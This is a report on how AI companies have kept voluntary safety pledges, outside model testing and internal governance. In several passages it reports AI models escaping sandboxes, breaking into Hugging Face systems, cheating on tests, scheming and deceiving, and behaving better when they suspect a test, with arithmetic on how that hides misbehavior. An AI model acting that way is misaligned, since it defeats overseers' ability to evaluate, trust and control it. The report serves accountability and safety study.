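Model weight security had the lowest average score, which the paper's abstract gives as 17% and its results section as 22.9%. The difference comes from Palantir, a data analytics company. The introduction lists it among 11 companies that scored zero, but the results table gives it full marks.

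### What a zero means

The researchers gave a company a zero whenever they found no adequate public evidence. But only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A lab might have excellent security and say nothing about it, because the details could help a thief. The figure for weight security therefore measures what companies disclosed, and their actual security could be much better.

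Secrecy doesn't explain all the low scores. At least one company passed each of the three questions on weight security, so Wang and colleagues think the others could say more without putting themselves at risk. Eight companies scored zero on the commitment to reward people for reporting flaws. Secrecy explains those scores even less well, since a reward can't attract researchers who have never heard of it.

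The scores can also be too generous. The evidence came from the companies, so a company that published a good policy and then ignored it wouldn't have lost a point. The researchers also gave credit for steps in the right direction even if the company contradicted them elsewhere. For example, Meta passed the question on protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety groups, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

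An overall score is a poor guide to how a company handles catastrophic risk. Nine of the 30 questions are about watermarking, privacy, children, and using AI to benefit society. Seven are about public reporting and three are about weight security, so reporting counts for more than twice as much. Giving each commitment equal weight would lower the average to 49%.

Very few companies passed some of the questions most closely related to catastrophic risk. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested for every danger listed in the commitments, including biological weapons and models copying themselves. They were also the only two that passed the question about sharing information with the government, because they had agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. Only Google and Inflection could show that they had empowered their trust and safety teams.

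The absorption prediction fits some of these results. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which is also good advertising. But many companies offered no rewards for reporting flaws, even though such rewards cost a large company little. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, the companies under the most competitive pressure, also did relatively well, averaging about 77%. An abolitionist could reply that none of the eight commitments set a level of danger at which a company had to stop. Even a perfect score wouldn't have shown that a lab would keep a promise that slowed it down a lot.

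### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, grades companies on their safety practices twice a year in its *AI Safety Index*. For the summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to June 3. They gave grades in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

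Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. Elon Musk's xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral all failed. The companies did worst on existential safety, where Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind got a D, and the other six got an F.

The grades measure practices against the panel's idea of what a responsible company would do, so a company can fail without having broken a promise. The panel had more discretion than Wang and colleagues did, because each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute published only the averages, so outsiders can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

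Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of the panelists share its concerns. Stuart Russell, for example, signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. A panel that doubts anyone can build superintelligence safely will naturally give low grades for existential safety to companies trying to build it. A reformer might accept every fact in the index and still grade the companies higher.

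Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes companies that let anyone download their models, because their customers can add their own safety controls. Not answering the institute's survey may also have lowered some companies' grades. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer it, and all three failing grades went to companies in that group.

The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. This is its most important finding about promises, and it doesn't depend on the grades. Anyone can check it by comparing old and new versions of the frameworks. The evidence is clearest for Anthropic and OpenAI, which had made the firmest pledges.

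The same four companies also used to ban military uses of their models but gradually dropped the bans between 2024 and 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. The bans had kept the companies from selling to potential customers, so dropping the bans fits the absorption prediction fairly well.

The institute hopes that public comparisons will embarrass companies into improving, as Karnofsky hopes comparisons of risk reports will. Max Tegmark told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", and that more than half the companies now answer it, although there was little or no interest at first. Since the winter edition, Meta's overall grade has risen from a D to a D+, but OpenAI's has fallen from a C+ to a C and xAI's from a D to an F. The index's grades therefore do not yet show a general improvement.

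### The Seoul deadline

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Mistral, Samsung and the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

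The leading labs published their frameworks by the deadline. That is only weak evidence that the promise changed their behavior, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had frameworks by the end of May 2024. Meta published its first one later, in the month of the Paris summit.

Other signatories did worse. In July 2026, 17 months after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute found that Z.ai had not published a framework, and the institute was still urging Mistral to publish a full one. Williams and Freund counted 12 companies that had adopted frameworks by March 2026. Even if all 12 had signed at Seoul, at least four of the 16 signatories would have lacked one more than a year after the deadline.

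The Seoul promise was easier to check than most of the White House commitments, because anyone could see whether a company had published a framework by the deadline. But a company can publish a framework that has little effect on its decisions. The index's reviewers found no procedure in xAI's framework linking its danger thresholds to decisions about releasing models.

Keeping the promise not to develop excessively dangerous models could have required much larger sacrifices. Anthropic's 2026 policy is hard to reconcile with that promise, because the company now promises to delay only in two situations that depend on its rivals. Anthropic could answer that the Seoul text let each company choose its own thresholds. On that reading, a company could keep the promise by raising its threshold whenever a model came close, so the promise would have restrained only companies that were willing to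 be restrained.

### What signing changed

A score compares a company's behavior with a standard, so it doesn't measure counterfactual impact.

Some of the White House results suggest that companies mostly promised what they were already doing. The first seven signatories scored 69.0% on average, and the eight that joined in September 2023 scored 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months before the cutoff, so Wang and colleagues doubt that extra time explains the gap. They think the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Part of their search also covered company actions since the beginning of 2023, so a company might have earned credit for something it did months before it signed.

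The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that works on safety. They averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten companies. The forum has published technical advice meant partly to help companies meet voluntary commitments, which may have raised its members' scores. But its members also have the most advanced models and the most reason to publish about safety, so they would probably have outscored the others without it.

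Engagement is more likely to have produced the agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. The institute didn't exist when OpenAI and Anthropic made their commitments in July 2023, so they can't have been giving it access already. But they might have welcomed government testers even without the commitments.

Low scores are just as hard to interpret, because a company that kept half its promises might have done even less without making them. Comparing each company's practices before and after signing, or comparing signatories with similar companies that refused to sign, would be more informative than another set of grades. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did about each commitment six months after making it, partly so that the public can tell whether they changed anything.

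### The accord of September 2026

Six companies made the newest promises on September 29, 2026, in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI. December reports list SpaceX instead of xAI. Microsoft and Amazon attended but didn't sign, and Zuckerberg reportedly wrote the draft (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*).

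The accord has fewer than 400 words, as New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) noted. Mascellino describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and that stop models from breaking into other systems.
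2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no new legal requirements, and The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) found it unclear what would happen to a company that didn't comply. The White House task force that deals with the companies told labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. But the accord itself gives the task force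 no penalty to impose.

The accord originally had no deadlines either, but the companies agreed to some on December 3. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, each company is supposed to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is supposed to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to aim for its board committee to meet to review compliance.

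So far, the companies have complied mainly by agreeing on dates. They have no deadline for finishing an audit, and none of them seems to have completed one under the accord. They could also meet some of the promises without changing much. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, observed that the signatories had already adopted several of the practices. Anthropic, for instance, had already committed to hosting embedded evaluators.

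A company's controls can also fail. Deutscher mentions that an OpenAI model bypassed a mechanism meant to keep it off the web, then broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed cases in which their models got out of test environments. The promise to prevent such break-ins may be the easiest one for outsiders to test, because victims have good reason to complain in public.

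The dates are an improvement on the 2023 commitments, but the accord repeats some of the flaws Wang and colleagues found in those commitments. Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, made the same promises as companies that mainly build models. The companies are supposed to watch how models behave in "critical areas", but *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that nobody has defined these. The auditors will report to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the deadlines announced in December is for publishing their findings.

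## Whether outside testers gained real access

Under the September accord, six companies are supposed to hire outside auditors, but an auditor can judge only what the company lets it see. Outside testers see much more now than they did in 2023. Some work in the labs' offices and read models' unedited reasoning, whereas earlier testers often got a nearly finished model and very little time to test it. But testers still can't stop a release, and a lab that dislikes their findings doesn't have to invite them back.

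### From Bletchley to the first agreements

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that leading AI companies and a group of governments had agreed to work together on testing new models before release. Britain's new AI Safety Institute was to do much of the testing. The agreement was set out in a statement by the summit's chair, which did not specify which models the labs would share or how early.

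Private testers started earlier than government ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says the company has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. In April 2024, however, Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not let the British institute test their latest models before release, and that only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to pre-release testing. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico that AI companies couldn't jump through hoops in every country. The practical objection was reasonable, but it applied just as much in November 2023, when Meta joined the agreement.

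Some labs soon became more willing to give outside testers access. Anthropic let the British institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it in June 2024. That August, the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Later that year, the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 and published the results.

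### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without a report on its safety tests. It published a short model card 22 days later. A fuller document, published on April 28, mentioned outside testers but didn't name them.

In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter, organized by PauseAI's British branch, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the promises it made in Seoul. Google told TIME that it had given the model to Britain's institute, but only after the March release. It also said that other outside experts, including Apollo Research, had tested the model.

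Google had called the March version experimental and didn't make the finished model generally available until June. If only the June release counts, the institute received the model in time. But anyone could use the experimental version, so the public was already exposed to whatever risks it carried. If a lab can decide which public releases count, it can also decide when its promise to allow testing before release applies.

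The dispute also illustrates Mowshowitz's point that only public anger enforces a voluntary commitment. Here, campaigners for a halt to AI development enforced a promise that reformers had helped to obtain. They got an explanation from Google five months after the release.

### Two renamed institutes

By then both governments had changed the purpose of their institutes. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes how Britain's became the AI Security Institute after the Paris summit of February 2025 and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Months later the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), whose new tasks included guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

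People worried about catastrophe lost little when Britain's institute stopped studying bias. The change at CAISI, the American institute, is more awkward because it now has to look for dangers in the products of companies whose interests it is also supposed to defend abroad.

Even so, CAISI's testing expanded. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, having already renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match the Trump administration's priorities (MeriTalk, *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*). Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* said the agreements now covered every major American frontier lab, though its list of five leaves out Meta. There is no sign that any of the five agreements has lapsed.

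NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, outlines the terms in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Government testers can examine models before and after release, including in classified facilities. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers measure what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on advanced models that were still unreleased.

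This is deeper access than the British institute had in early 2024. But NIST describes the work in terms of national security and international competition, and doesn't mention any power to hold back a model. The agreements are meant to encourage "voluntary product improvements".

Britain's institute can't require labs to submit models for testing either. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to "a top British AI safety institute", according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). The refusal doesn't seem to have ended the relationship. On December 3, Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore told an MP in a written answer that the AI Security Institute had strong relationships with developers, including Anthropic, and still tested the most capable models before deployment (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). Elmore didn't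 mention the refusal. His answer could accurately describe what the institute usually does, but the institute can't promise to test any particular model.

### What a test before release can miss

OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, shows that outside testers can get early access and still be rushed. OpenAI said it gave outside testers early versions of o3 as well as the final candidates, in a reply reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025). One of those testers, METR, complained that it had much less time than with the earlier o1, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR still caught o3 trying to cheat on its tests, and warned that its results probably understated what the model could do and that testing capabilities before release was "not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself". OpenAI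 denied compromising on safety.

In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was tested on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, through the kind of remote connection that developers use to build products (METR, 2026). The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved before, so METR couldn't determine the limits of its abilities. Doing so would have required harder tasks, not more time. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but based this partly on background trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

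A test of this kind gives only a lower limit on a model's abilities, because when a model fails a task, the tester may not have found the right way to draw out the ability. As models solve more of the available tasks, testers depend more on what the company tells them.

Testing the final version of a model is also too late to catch some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such a test could not have caught problems like OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A lab may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and a misaligned model could interfere with its successor's training during that time. The danger also depends on things a tester can't learn from the model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers everywhere the model runs.

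For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write before they answer. METR used this access to assess the danger from AI agents working inside the companies. The access was more sensitive than access to a finished product, and the labs gave it to an outsider months before the September accord.

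### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic went further in October 2026. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access, and that the company was also working with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risk, and the consulting firm Accenture. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require them to remove some sensitive information.

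METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR stated its main conclusions freely but reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic told METR that the aim was to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

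Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full version of METR's report. The company refused on December 4. In the letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. White also summarized METR's main finding, with which Anthropic broadly agreed. On well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, and METR estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI's own contribution to research explained most of the acceleration.

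Byrne replied the same day in a letter also titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), asking for a confidential copy by December 11. He accepted there was a case for keeping the material out of the public report, but argued that this didn't justify withholding it from a committee doing its job.

Anthropic has a good reason not to publish the redacted material, since instructions for speeding up AI research would help its rivals go faster, which would be bad for safety as well as for Anthropic. This is a weaker reason for refusing to show Parliament the report in confidence, although committees can leak. Everyone outside has to rely on METR's judgment, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

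METR's independence therefore matters. Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, calling METR understaffed for the job and too close to the people it assesses. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify many of METR's employees.

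METR's financial ties to AI companies are weaker, since donations fund it, although the companies have given it free access to models. METR also publicly questioned Anthropic's August judgment about the threshold for automated research, which a captured evaluator would have had little reason to do. Gyges's complaint about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic can revoke any power METR has there.

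### Four assessors at OpenAI

Sam Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access was much narrower than an employee's.

Apollo Research has the broadest written brief. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six staff will investigate whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's control over them. They will look for such attempts during training, testing and everyday internal use, and will also examine whether OpenAI could detect a model's reasoning about undermining that control.

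The other groups have more specific jobs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's descriptions of them. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, and will set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work, which seems right. The work may make the models safer, but it won't tell outsiders much about whether OpenAI is careful.

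Transluce described the terms of its access in unusual detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will spend six weeks checking whether OpenAI's tests can detect deception, manipulation and attempts to cheat for a reward. They can see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and many transcripts from earlier training and test runs. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce takes no payment, will report which requests OpenAI turned down, and can appeal to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

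Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and those findings will go to the board's committee instead. This is a serious restriction, because the main argument for putting evaluators inside a lab is that danger can arise in internal models long before release. If Transluce finds such a danger, the public will learn about it only if OpenAI chooses to disclose it or the same problem appears in a released model.

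OpenAI also restricts assessors' conversations with its employees. Apollo can't publish what it learns from them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts the assessors, the assessors have to tell the company before any substantive discussion, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx values such conversations because employees can point out what an assessor has missed.

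OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. A worried employee might still hesitate to approach an assessor who has to tell management about the conversation.

Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible groups, but he doesn't think the program meets Altman's pledge. Transluce agrees about its own part, writing that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI planned a second phase with Transluce for early 2027, with broader and deeper access, so it may still keep Altman's pledge.

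### How the arrangements compare

| | CAISI | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Timing** | Before and after release | Ongoing, including internal use | Four months, from training to internal use | Six weeks from early December |
| **Depth of access** | Models, often with safeguards reduced or removed | Employee-like, including internal tools | Selected models, training data and approved staff | A handful of models, with raw reasoning and selected tests |
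| **Right to publish** | Mainly informs the government and the developer | Publishes its conclusions; Anthropic can redact evidence | Publishes two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | Publishes on released models only; OpenAI can request redactions |
| **Power to delay release** | None | None | None | None |
| **Who can end it** | Voluntary for the company | Anthropic can withdraw access | Ends unless both sides renew it | Ends unless both sides agree on the next phase |

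Testers' right to publish has improved most. Even when evaluators can't publish the evidence, they can say that the company withheld it, which gives critics and politicians something to ask about. Byrne would not have known what to request if METR had not disclosed the redactions.

This part of the record counts against the simplest form of the absorption prediction. Labs have given outsiders more access as the models became more dangerous and the secrets more valuable, even though hosting evaluators takes staff time and makes leaks more likely. However, none of these arrangements necessarily slows a lab down, and the absorption prediction is mainly about reforms that do. The labs have also kept the right to redact information that would help their competitors.

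In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that outside testers can't change companies' behavior on their own. She wants measurement standards, a way to tell relevant outsiders when a model fails, and an obligation for companies to fix the problems testers find. Rubio-Licht adds that a lab should have to change a model that fails or keep it off the market. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body to test models before release, after Demis Hassabis suggested one similar to the organization that regulates American stockbrokers. Such a body might be able to enforce that requirement, but only if its members couldn't leave when they disliked a result.

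Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. But Anthropic's evaluators are there at the company's invitation, while a bank can't send its supervisors home because they represent a government that can punish it.

### Models that suspect a test

Even evaluators with excellent access need to know whether a model behaves the same way when they aren't watching. In December 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that a new model often considered whether it was in a test. Although a model may consider this without acting on it, earlier joint work by Apollo and OpenAI showed that models' awareness of tests and oversight affects their behavior.

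This can distort a result substantially. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of tasks it thinks are real, and never when it suspects a test. A tester gives it 1,000 tasks, and it suspects a test in 900 of them. It behaves well in those 900 and misbehaves in 10 of the other 100, so the tester records a misbehavior rate of 1%, a tenth of the true rate.

A tester who can read the model's reasoning can set aside the 900 tasks where the model was suspicious and find the 10% rate in the rest. This gives the right answer only if the remaining 100 tasks are otherwise typical and the model writes down its suspicions. A tester using the ordinary remote connection might see only the 1% rate across all 1,000 tasks.

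Test awareness therefore makes shallow access less valuable and deep access more valuable. Apollo plans to study how models behave during ordinary work inside OpenAI, which avoids part of the problem because the tasks are real. METR's access to records from OpenAI's training also helps, because the records may show whether training rewarded a model for looking good to its graders.

Even testers with good access still need a way to measure risk. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the AI-risk researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training only taught the models to do well on them. Cotra wants companies to make their evidence about risk public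 so that researchers can work out standards, and Anthropic's redactions prevent that.

### Whether a test has ever held up a release

There seems to be no public case of an outside test delaying the release of a frontier model. A lab could have delayed one quietly, and a confidentiality agreement might stop the tester from saying so. But labs like to publicize their sacrifices, and Amodei's list of nine costly decisions would have been a natural place to mention such a delay at Anthropic.

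The nearest thing to an exception is Claude Opus 4. Apollo tested an early version in 2025 and advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even internally, because the model schemed and deceived people so often. Anthropic published the advice in the model's system card, the technical report that accompanies a release. Anthropic attributed much of the behavior to a problem it had fixed before releasing the final version that May. Apollo's test may have made the fix more urgent, but Anthropic might well have made it anyway.

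Outside testers have more clearly changed how companies protect their products. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT agent and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. In October 2026, METR reported gaps in OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. OpenAI has since extended the monitoring and, as Mowshowitz notes, provisionally agreed to another test. OpenAI could make these improvements without holding back a model.

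The recent slowdowns had a different cause. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their reinforcement learning to improve safety after a wave of incidents in which models misbehaved.

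## What happened to safety staff and governance inside the labs

Unlike outside testers, the people who run a lab can hold back a model. Many reformers took jobs at frontier labs or seats on their boards because they expected to have a say when safety would cost money. OpenAI has the longest history of insiders trying to use that influence.

### OpenAI's compute pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than humans. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, an alignment researcher formerly at DeepMind. The team aimed to solve the problem within four years, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then.

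The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fixed amount of computing power. If OpenAI's total grew tenfold, the team's share would fall to 2%. But chips were scarce, so the pledge was an early test of whether a lab would keep a promise to its safety staff when that left fewer chips for products.

### The board that fired Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors fired the CEO, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. Safety staff have never had the power to fire a CEO. The directors had it because they governed the nonprofit that controlled the business, and their duty was to the nonprofit's mission, not to investors.

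More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Microsoft had offered to hire them. The employees had money at stake, because the crisis endangered a planned sale of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Sutskever signed the letter and said he regretted his part in the firing. Altman was back within five days, and of the four directors who had fired him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

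It is still unclear how much the firing had to do with safety. A law firm hired by the new board concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. Toner later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, which would make safety part of the breakdown. Whatever their motives, the directors had clear legal authority to fire Altman, but they couldn't keep him out because the staff could leave and take most of the company's value with them.

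### The end of the superalignment team

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved their team within days, moving the remaining members to other research groups. Fortune reported that month that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never come close to giving it 20%. Fortune relied on about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, and OpenAI has not published figures that contradict their account.

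Leike wrote on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time and resigned when the disagreement reached a breaking point. He thought OpenAI should spend much more of its effort on security, monitoring and preparing for the next generation of models. He wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever, who left at the same time, said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AI.

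The compute pledge fits the absorption prediction well. OpenAI announced it to wide praise, apparently didn't deliver the chips when the team asked for them, and closed the team less than a year into a four-year project.

Vox then reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize the company. Those who refused could lose vested equity, the shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit that spring, had refused to sign and expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth. Altman said he hadn't known about the provision and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, though Vox found his signature on company documents that allowed OpenAI to do so. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it wouldn't enforce the terms, and Kokotajlo kept his shares.

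Anthropic had also put non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements. In July 2024 it said it was removing them and wouldn't enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns.

### What OpenAI's nonprofit kept

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a restructuring in which its nonprofit would hold shares in the business but no longer control it. Former employees and other critics objected, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, examined the plan. OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control and completed a revised version of the restructuring that October.

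The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, got about 26% of the new company and the right to appoint and remove its directors. It gave up its claim to all profits above a cap on investors' returns. That claim could have been worth far more than this stake if AI became as valuable as OpenAI expects. The nonprofit kept a safety committee that can stop a model's release. The company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they make decisions about safety and security.

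On paper, this safeguard is more specific than the one the board had in 2023, and OpenAI agreed to it with two state governments that can enforce it. But most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and there is no public sign that the committee has stopped a release. One observer quoted by Fortune (2026) wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement should the structure make it hard to sell shares to the public at a reasonable valuation. That pressure has eased for now. Altman said in September that OpenAI wouldn't go public this year because it had too much safety work to do, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

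### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders wanted a board that investors couldn't control. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five people with no financial stake in the company who choose a growing share of its directors. The trustees lose no money if Anthropic gives up revenue for safety.

The trust's main power is to elect and remove directors. According to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy under Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing. But *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article published in German by Bilanz, described the trust as able to block important decisions. A rule in Anthropic's charter, described by loops in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), may explain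 the difference. Anthropic has to notify the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, presumably so that the trust's directors can try to prevent them. The agreement that governs the trust was still secret when loops wrote.

So far, the trust's only publicly known use of its power has been to appoint directors. In April 2026, it chose Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, to fill the last of its four seats on the seven-member board. Another of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and by early October the trust hadn't replaced him. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with Dario Amodei able to break a tie. The trust's directors had held a majority for only about a month. There is no public record of the trust removing a director or objecting when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment.

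Shareholders may also be able to overrule the trust. The trust's designers, in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), described a check on the trustees that requires a supermajority of stockholders, with the required supermajority growing over time. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Mowshowitz concludes from the recent filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

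If he is right, the trust can protect Anthropic's founders from impatient investors, but it can't do much to restrain the founders if most of the staff agree with them, which is the case abolitionists worry about.

### From 13 signatures to more than 1,300

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public about the dangers of AI. They wanted companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbade criticism and to let staff raise concerns anonymously. Six of the 13 withheld their names.

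Two years later, a much larger group signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an employee petition asking the US government to support ways of slowing AI development. It had 1,134 signatures by July 28, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and more than 1,300 by September. The signers included staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They wrote that AI companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for people to understand or control the results.

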